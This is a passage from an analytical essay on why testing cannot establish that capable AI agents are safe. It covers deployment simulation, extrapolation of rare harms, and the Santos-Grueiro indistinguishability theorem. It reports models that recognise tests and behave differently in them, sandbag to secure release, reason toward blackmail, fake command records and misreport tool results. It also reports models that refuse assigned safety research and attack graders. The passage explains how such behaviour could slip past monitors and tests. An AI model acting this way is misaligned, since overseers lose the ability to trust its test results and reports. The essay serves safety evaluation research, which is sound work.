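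If the company knows what share of failures its grader notices, it can correct for the rest. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*, and the company can compensate by running twice as many tests. With a capable agent, nobody knows the share. It may well be lowest for the worst failures, since an agent that has done something forbidden has a reason to hide it. Some of the ExploitGym agents faked records of their commands. If the grader never notices a certain kind of failure, clean tests provide no evidence about how rare it is, however many the company runs.

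Longer tasks require further assumptions about how one step affects the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives statistical limits on the probability that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. According to the paper, these limits hold only under assumptions that audits do not test, and they can change substantially if those assumptions change.

### A million years of testing

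Engineers have faced this problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli started from the same formula and considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers would have to wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

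Finding and fixing faults does not shorten this wait enough, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and removing them helps less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures from the testing of a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

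Another way to avoid the wait is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can confirm this independence without running the tests that the method was supposed to replace. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are hard for every team to handle correctly.

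If a company uses three AI monitors to watch its agent, and all three are copies of one model that miss the same 1% of forbidden commands, one in a hundred of those commands will get past all of them. The company might wrongly estimate one in a million by multiplying the three miss rates.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should believe after a clean test. They used Bayes' theorem and started from a mathematical form of complete ignorance about the failure rate. After a time *t*₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time *t* is then

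*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of lasting another year, and an even chance of lasting another billion hours requires a billion hours without failure first. Someone who had good reasons to trust the system before the test can claim better odds. But if the target is a million hours and the test lasts 1,000, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that this person must essentially believe before the test that the system will meet the target, and that belief needs its own scientific foundation.

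A developer's good record is some evidence that its next model will be safe, but not much. If a method of development has succeeded *k* times out of *k*, and people knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). By this formula, after ten safe models, the chance that the eleventh is unsafe is 1 in 12. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably too optimistic, because it treats the new product as similar to the old ones. Their objection is stronger for AI models, because companies release them to do new things.

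Complex systems can still be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly had at most three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using many of them, not from tests beforehand.

### How much evidence each test provides

A clean test can be strong evidence about common failures and almost worthless for rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this by comparing two hypotheses, that a model's rate of harmful answers is *p* and that it is half of *p*. A clean result on *n* prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

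[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result lowers the odds greatly if *p* is 1%, multiplying them by 0.07, but only slightly if *p* is 0.1%, multiplying them by 0.77. Kaur examined eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Testers can learn more from each attempt by choosing it well. In Kaur's illustration, which uses invented percentages, a skilled team would get a harmful answer from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. One unsuccessful attempt then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, as much as about 4,400 prompts that produced no harmful answer would at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the team would succeed 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, its failure provides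 no evidence. A real team would have to estimate its own percentages by attacking models already known to be safe or unsafe, which it can't do for a system more capable than any that exists.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Tests usually consist of questions that someone wrote or selected because they were difficult, so the failure rate in a test need not resemble the rate in use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that tries to estimate the rate in use directly, called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

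1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed. Cut each one off after a randomly chosen message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Have an automated auditor search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add anything important to the list of known misbehaviours, fix the instructions by which another model will recognise each one, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
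5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The fifth step makes this a forecast that can turn out to be wrong, and few safety tests produce one. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, some involving forbidden content and others dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done.

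The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI's existing tests cover only forbidden content and use difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the existing tests in seven. Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where neither the old model nor the new one had failed any prompt, so the tests couldn't show which was worse.

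Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 comparisons, on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that reflects this will score well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

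The researchers compared these two forecasts formally, scoring each by how probable it had made the observed counts. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). So it had no overall advantage over assuming that nothing would change. A few of the rates, per 100,000 responses, show why:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
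|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, but it wrongly predicted that invented facts would become much rarer. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. This happened at 21 times the predicted rate.

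When the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast for eight of 11 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate had changed less, it was more accurate for only three of nine. Large changes matter more to a company deciding whether to release a model, so this counts in the method's favour. But the company doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, and a simulation that predicts large changes where there are none will cause false alarms.

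Most of the large errors seem fixable, because they came from differences between the simulated software and the real service. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, which removed any difference between old and new users, most of the largest errors remained. Without the software differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

The timing of the forecasts also calls for some caution, because the final set did not exist when OpenAI decided to release GPT-5.4. The researchers registered a first set before the model's release in March, then replaced it on 20 April after improving the simulation. They looked at the real results only the next day, so the results could not have influenced the forecasts.

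### The rarest behaviour the simulation can detect

The rule of three still limits this method. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate at which a behaviour can be measured at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

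Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour takes more data than measuring a known one, because an auditor may overlook a single strange response. Williams and colleagues assumed that their auditor would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in the roughly 700,000 real conversations they checked after GPT-5.4's release. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. To meet that target, each kind would have to occur in at least 0.00286% of responses, or one in 35,000. A behaviour this common would occur about 20 times in the sample on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times.

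The auditor found nothing new in GPT-5.4. The researchers found that the simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. But they established this in hindsight and for one fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence about how well the auditor would notice something rarer or better hidden.

### Realistic tests, tools and public data

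Replayed conversations also look much less like tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour by whether they came from a test. It labelled as tests 5.38% of real conversations, 5.12% of simulated ones and 99–100% of the records from six groups of traditional tests. Many of the mislabelled real conversations came from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork. These figures suggest that the simulation is realistic for chat, but they do not prove that a model could never distinguish simulated conversations from real ones.

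Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and services that have since changed in other ways. Letting an unreleased agent act on the real systems could cause the harm that the company wants to forecast. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the agent's tool replies, and tested this on about 120,000 records of coding work by its own staff. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated record mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulating model the original record, the code as it had been at the time, past tool replies and read-only access to some services.

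Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When two models were compared, the one forecast to be better was in fact better 63.9% of the time.

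*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion analysis of five models, found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and actual rates. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Old chats contain little of the work that agents now do, so an outside auditor can use WildChat for a rough check of a chatbot but would learn little from it about the research agent.

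### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

Jones and colleagues tried to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. They used the fact that a language model draws its answers at random, so a query it usually refuses may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call a query's probability of producing the harm its elicitation probability. Measuring it lets a tester tell a fairly dangerous query from a harmless one, even if the model refuses both when asked once.

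Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. This is roughly what the worst query will reach in a deployment of *n* queries. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows the rule

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *C* and *k* are positive numbers. They estimate both from the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extend the curve to larger *n*. The theory behind this concerns the largest values in big samples, and hydrologists use similar theory to estimate the worst flood in a century.

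Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in the number of queries has halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the worst query would therefore produce a harmful answer one time in ten, even though the test would almost certainly have produced none.

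A model assigns a probability to every token, so a tester with access to these probabilities can calculate the chance of one particular harmful answer directly, even a chance of 10⁻⁸, without sampling a hundred million answers. But the same information might be worded in many ways, and estimating the combined probability of all the wordings requires sampling.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by altering the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then giving those answers less weight to correct for this. If the altered copy gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 for a given query. It will tend to miss harmful answers that the original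 sometimes gives but the altered copy almost never does.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues asked four Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

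The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were off by less than a factor of ten, the others must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. In many of these cases the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. Such errors may not matter if the company cares only about the worst query, but tiny probabilities add up over a large deployment. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

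The researchers also studied choices a model might make without a malicious user. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the test had led to a bad choice, which is when a company most needs a forecast. The simpler method's error in those cases was 18 points. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does with real tools.

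The curve depends on only ten queries, so a different random test set can change the forecast considerably. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion requires a million-fold extrapolation. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, so the worst query can be much more dangerous than forecast.

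### Harms that neither method can estimate

The rate of a harm is how often the opportunity arises multiplied by how often the agent takes it. Suppose the company's next research agent will be the first with permission to change the cluster's security settings. No agent in the old records could have switched off its own monitor, so replaying those assignments with their old permissions can't show whether the new agent would. Extrapolating to a billion such assignments doesn't help, because even the most dangerous of them wouldn't give the agent the opportunity.

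This has already happened in a milder form. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, in internal use, a model built to work for very long periods failed in new ways that the company's existing pre-release tests had not captured. Testers can create a missing opportunity, but only if they think of it. They then learn how often the agent takes the opportunity in their test, but must still guess how often the opportunity will arise in use.

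Other harms can happen only once, such as an agent permanently taking over a company's systems. The fifth step of deployment simulation, comparing the forecast with what happened, would then come too late to correct anything. A low rate per use is also not enough, because the company needs the harm never to happen. To keep the chance of one such event in 1.2 billion uses below 1%, the rate per use must be below one in 120 billion. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low takes 360 billion tests without a failure.

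Even this calculation treats every use of the agent as a separate trial. If a takeover requires many copies of the agent to act together, each whole deployment is one trial, and the company has run very few. Ten earlier deployments without a takeover show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is no more than 26% per deployment (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). This limit applies to the new agent only if it is no more dangerous than the old ones.

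## Tests that the system recognises as tests

Every estimate from a test relies on the agent behaving the same way in similar situations during real use, which it may not do if it can tell tests from real use. Suppose the research agent completes 3,000 test assignments without a false report, but recognises 90% of them as tests and is always honest in those. The company can then learn about its honesty in ordinary work only from the other 300. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000. If the agent recognises every test, the clean results set no limit on that rate.

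A system that recognises a test may behave differently in it than it would in ordinary use. Testers can't remove this distribution shift simply by adding the missing situations to the test, because any situation they add is also part of a test. The shift is more likely with more intelligent models, which notice more of the inconsistencies in an invented setting and can better work out what the tester hopes to see. The model need not intend to deceive anyone, just as an employee may take more care when the manager is watching without having planned to.

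Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. People often confuse this with whether the model mentions the test in its reasoning or changes its behaviour because of it. The research agent could recognise a test without mentioning it, or remark that an assignment looks like a test and then do what it would have done anyway.

Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory that tests AI models, placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% for evaluation awareness, and three Chinese models scored 60%, 39% and 17%. News reports differ on what this score measures. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes it as showing that a model recognised the test and adjusted its responses. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026)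 defines evaluation awareness only as recognising the test. If the score measures only recognition, a model could score 80% and still behave the same way in tests and in use.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 records of chats and agent work, half from tests and half from real use. They asked each model whether a record came from a test, wording the question five different ways. Two people did the same task. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports the scores, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. On agent work, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 and the people scored 0.996. Chats were harder to classify, and the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 while the people scored 0.81.

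People scored almost perfectly on agent work, which suggests that these tests were easy to spot, so the models' high scores may partly reflect unrealistic tests. All the models also mislabelled too many ordinary records as tests, and the question itself made some of them suspect a test. The models often identified a test's purpose correctly. Given a list of possible purposes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right one 84% of the time without being told that the record came from a test. Without a list, it was right nearly half the time.

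Newer models seem to be better at recognising tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, discusses the strengths and weaknesses of the company's testing methods. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's models show a similar trend. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor.

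### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Models that reason in words sometimes write that a task looks like a test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tracked how often the o3 model did this during a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. The model had not yet had any safety training. Over this stage, the share of samples from alignment tests in which o3 mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not started calling everything an alignment test.

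The researchers also measured a broader behaviour they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden checks will run on its code. Metagaming became more common on both kinds of test. It also rose where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

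Later training, between the end of this stage and release, cut metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in a test that strongly pushed the model to falsify records. Misbehaviour in that test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader, and the researchers are still looking for a way to tell which. In another test, with a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

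A low rate of such remarks is therefore poor evidence that a model rarely recognises tests. When asked, Claude Opus 4.6 identified more tests than its predecessor, but O'Brien reports that it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Forkast, a news site, reports a similar fall for OpenAI's models. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or mentioned fewer of those it recognised.

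### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model may behave well in scenarios it recognises as tests simply because those scenarios give it less reason to misbehave. To find out whether recognition causes the good behaviour, researchers have to keep the task the same and change whether the model believes the task is a test.

In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 313 requests for forbidden content and began each model's reasoning with a statement that this was an evaluation. The share of safe responses rose by 33 percentage points on average, and from 9% to 98% for QwQ-32B. For five of the models, it changed by seven points or less. The inserted statement may also have worked as a reminder to be careful, which is different from a model recognising a test by itself. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that harmful covert behaviour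 rose when researchers removed awareness of the test and fell when they added it.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut cheating from 34% to 7%. It had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

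Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes research at Google DeepMind in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise. In one case it reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's solution. A model may also hide its abilities. OpenAI and Apollo Research told o3 that scoring above a certain level would block its release. Under this condition, the released version misbehaved in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% at the end of the earlier training stage.

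Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, directly compared tests with real use on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or wrong. For instance, an agent that thinks the test is about persistence might push past a warning that it would obey in ordinary work.

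A model can behave better or worse in tests than in real use, depending on what it predicts the tester wants. A company therefore can't assume that real behaviour will be somewhat worse than behaviour in tests.

### Testing models as research assistants

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models in a role much like the research agent's, giving them research tasks that they had opportunities to sabotage. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. They worked in a simulation of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, being used inside the company. Another model played the user and produced the results of commands. The tasks involved changing or monitoring an AI model, for example making it less inclined to preserve itself. In some scenarios, the model to be changed was the one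 under test.

To check that the simulation was realistic, the researchers took records of their own staff using Claude Code and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They then showed the Claude models pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to come from a test. Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

The models were much better at recognising the tests that offered a chance of sabotage, and often gave the high stakes as their reason. Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness caused by the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from awareness caused by the task itself. Testers can fix an implausible reply, but a test of sabotage has to include something worth sabotaging, which can itself make the model suspect a test. This matters less if real assignments look just as suspicious, because the model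 would then suspect a test in both cases. In a forum comment, Ivanov calls suspicion during real use an acceptable side effect if models can't tell tests from use. Real assignments may look this suspicious at a company that asks its AI agent to help train the agent's successor.

The researchers found no confirmed cases of sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of cases, but people reviewed a selection of these and judged them all to be false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often openly refused to do the safety research, which is inconvenient for a company but much easier to deal with than secret sabotage. Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but the researchers could not see its reasoning.

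Souly and colleagues say they might have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of not being caught, or only after some trigger they did not try. They also tested only one kind of sabotage, in a limited set of scenarios. In addition, the model playing the user could go back and try a different approach after the tested model mentioned a test. This could favour conversations in which the tested model recognised the test but did not mention it, though the researchers expect the effect to be minor.

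### How much of this awareness is harmless?

Many test prompts are obviously artificial, and a model that comments on this may just be reading carefully. OpenAI's study of o3 states that metagaming is not harmful in itself. In the AISI tests, models often mentioned that they might be in a test and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. Metagaming also seems rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled coding conversations between its staff and AI, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses.

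cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term evaluation invariance for behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's written principles for Claude ask for this, and they allow the model to point out that it suspects a test. If the research agent had this property, it could recognise every test and its results would still be good evidence. The company therefore needs to measure invariance, and counting remarks about tests does not do that.

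The harmless explanation probably covers many of these remarks. But an agent would also need to recognise tests in order to behave well only in tests, and the experiments above show that some models' behaviour does change. An agent that recognises a test may also still behave badly during it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that a scorer was judging them, and attacked partly to learn how the scorer worked.

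### Different aims, identical test results

An agent that recognises tests and is always honest could produce exactly the same results as one that is honest only when it recognises a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem. Let *θ* stand for a model's underlying aims. A model with these aims takes action *a* with probability *π_θ*(*a* | *h*, *z*), where *h* is what has happened so far and *z* is any information available to the model that is correlated with being tested. The theorem assumes that:

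- testers see only the model's behaviour, and only on a finite set of histories;
- some possible aims make behaviour depend on *z*;
- two different aims, *θ* and *θ*′, lead to the same behaviour in everything the test covers and to different behaviour elsewhere.

The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities that the tester presents each input and that the model gives each response, averaged over the values of *z* that occur in tests. The tester's probabilities do not depend on the model's aims, and by assumption the model's probabilities are the same for *θ* and *θ*′. Each possible record therefore has the same probability under both aims, so no analysis of the results can determine which aim the model has, however many times the test is repeated.

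Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with agents that must cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another uses the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. A third takes a dangerous shortcut whenever there are few guardrails. All three can pass the test, though only the third pursues a different aim. The theorem therefore covers ordinary fragility as well as deliberate deception.

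Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when its prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently otherwise. This proves that such models can exist, but provides no evidence about how often ordinary training produces them.

### Is this more than the problem of induction?

Logically, the theorem adds little to the problem of induction, which is that no number of observed cases guarantees anything about unobserved ones. Its last assumption already supplies two aims that agree on every test and differ elsewhere, and the proof would still work without *z*. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that philosophers of science have long known that finite evidence fits many hypotheses, but says this case differs because the test influences the behaviour it measures.

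Past inspections can't rule out that a bridge stands up only while inspectors are watching, but engineers ignore this possibility because a bridge has no way of detecting inspectors. The problem is more serious in practice for a language model, which can often detect a test and may have been rewarded in training for pleasing a grader. Drawing the test cases at random from real use, which is the normal way to make an induction safer, also fails if the model can still tell that they are tests.

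The theorem does not determine how probable the bad possibility is. Suppose that before testing, the company thinks there is a 60% chance that its agent is always honest, a 10% chance that it is honest only in tests, and a 30% chance that it makes false reports everywhere. A long test with no false reports practically rules out the third possibility. The probabilities of the other two become 0.6/0.7, or 86%, and 0.1/0.7, or 14%. The ratio between them is still six to one, and no further test of the same kind will change it. The company is right to be more confident in its agent, but the chance that the agent is honest only in tests has also risen.

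The theorem also concerns only whether testers can identify a model's aims. Safety does not always require this, since a bound such as the one on an isolated network holds whatever those aims are.

### How realistic would a test have to be?

If nothing available to the model reveals that it is being tested, it can't behave differently in tests, whatever its aims. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit for cases where something does:

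*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

Here *V* is the largest difference that testing can make to the probability of any kind of action, and *I* is the information that the model's surroundings provide about whether this is a test. *I* is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and the formula assumes that tests and real use are equally likely beforehand.

If *I* is 0.005, *V* can be at most 0.1. This bound is useful for common behaviour but weak for rare failures, because an agent that never made a false report in tests could still make false reports in up to 10% of real assignments. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the company would have to reduce *I* to 0.0000005.

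We can also express this limit in terms of accuracy. If the best possible method of telling tests from real use is right with probability *q*, then *V* is at most 2*q* − 1. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires *q* to be at most 50.05%, and confirming a figure so close to chance would take millions of comparisons. The 62% from the AISI tests measures how well one model did when asked. A better method might be more accurate, so this figure doesn't set an upper limit on *V*.

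More realistic tests are still useful because they make it harder for a model to behave differently in tests than in use, whether by accident or on purpose. Williams and colleagues' deployment simulation comes close to real use for chat by replaying real conversations. Agents that keep notes are harder to test. Fan and colleagues found that models with a memory of their five most recent tests were 2.55 times as likely as models without one to recognise that they were being evaluated, though the instructions in both cases prompted them to consider the possibility. Clearing the memory before each test would prevent this, but the company would then be testing a different agent from the one it uses.

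### Evidence from inside the model

Two models that give the same answers may produce them by different internal processes, so examining internal activity can provide evidence that the theorem's tester lacks. Anthropic already does this in automated audits. According to cheema, an investigator reviews each audit record using tools for interpreting the model's internal activity, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

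cheema objects that Anthropic reports little or nothing about how these choices changed, either in direction or in size. This is a serious gap, because the 43% could include cases where the model took more care as well as cases where it dismissed the scenario as unreal and behaved worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit's results for the effect of awareness. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use, which measures the effect more directly but only for situations that occur in both.

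Evidence from inside the system also has to be interpreted. Santos-Grueiro points out that researchers do not yet know which internal features indicate lasting good aims and which indicate a habit limited to certain situations.

Another approach is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards a certain style of code and that the developer prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, they implied the reverse. The measure is

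grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader favours it) − (rate when the developer favours it).

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points, which means the model follows the grader. A negative gap would mean it follows the developer. The researchers checked the method on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been deliberately trained to cheat its graders. Its gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

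In successive versions of o3 from before its safety training, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The researchers then tried a test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and later needs that tool to finish its task. The late version's choice to keep or break its promise depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. Unlike an ordinary test, this method can distinguish keeping a promise out of honesty from keeping it because the grader rewards honesty, since it creates situations where the two motives lead to different actions.

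The method requires access to the model's weights, and it can distinguish only between aims the researchers have thought of. It also depends on the model believing the documents. A model that recognised that they were false might show no gap even if its only aim were to please its grader.

Developers could use such measurements in training by penalising a model when it is detected thinking about tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research warn that this could teach the model to avoid detection, whether the detector reads its written reasoning or its internal activity. The measurements would then improve even if the model's behaviour did not, so a company that wants to use a detector as evidence has good reason not to train with it.

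## What can be assured without predicting every action

Developers can also judge a system by its design, not only by its behaviour in tests. Deep Blue's programmers did this when they ran it against Kasparov without knowing which moves it would make. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, explains that they reasoned about how the program searched through possible games, and so came to a justified but abstract belief that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively about how to do so.

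The Arbital page *Vinge's Principle* states as a general rule that, in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who designs a smarter agent, including an AI that rewrites its own code, must therefore approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will observe, think or do. The designer needs a conclusion that covers all the possibilities, such as "whatever the agent observes, its action will meet requirement *R*".

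### A guarantee for inputs that nobody has tried

A program that sorts a list of numbers gives a simple example. The requirement has two parts: for every input, the output must be in order, and it must contain exactly the same numbers as the input. One method works like this:

1. Start with an empty output list, which is trivially in order.
2. Take the next number from the input and insert it just before the first larger number in the output, or at the end if there is none.
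3. Everything before the new number is now no larger than it, and everything after it is larger. So if the output was in order before the insertion, it still is.
4. Each insertion adds one number and loses none. When the input runs out, the output contains every number, in order.

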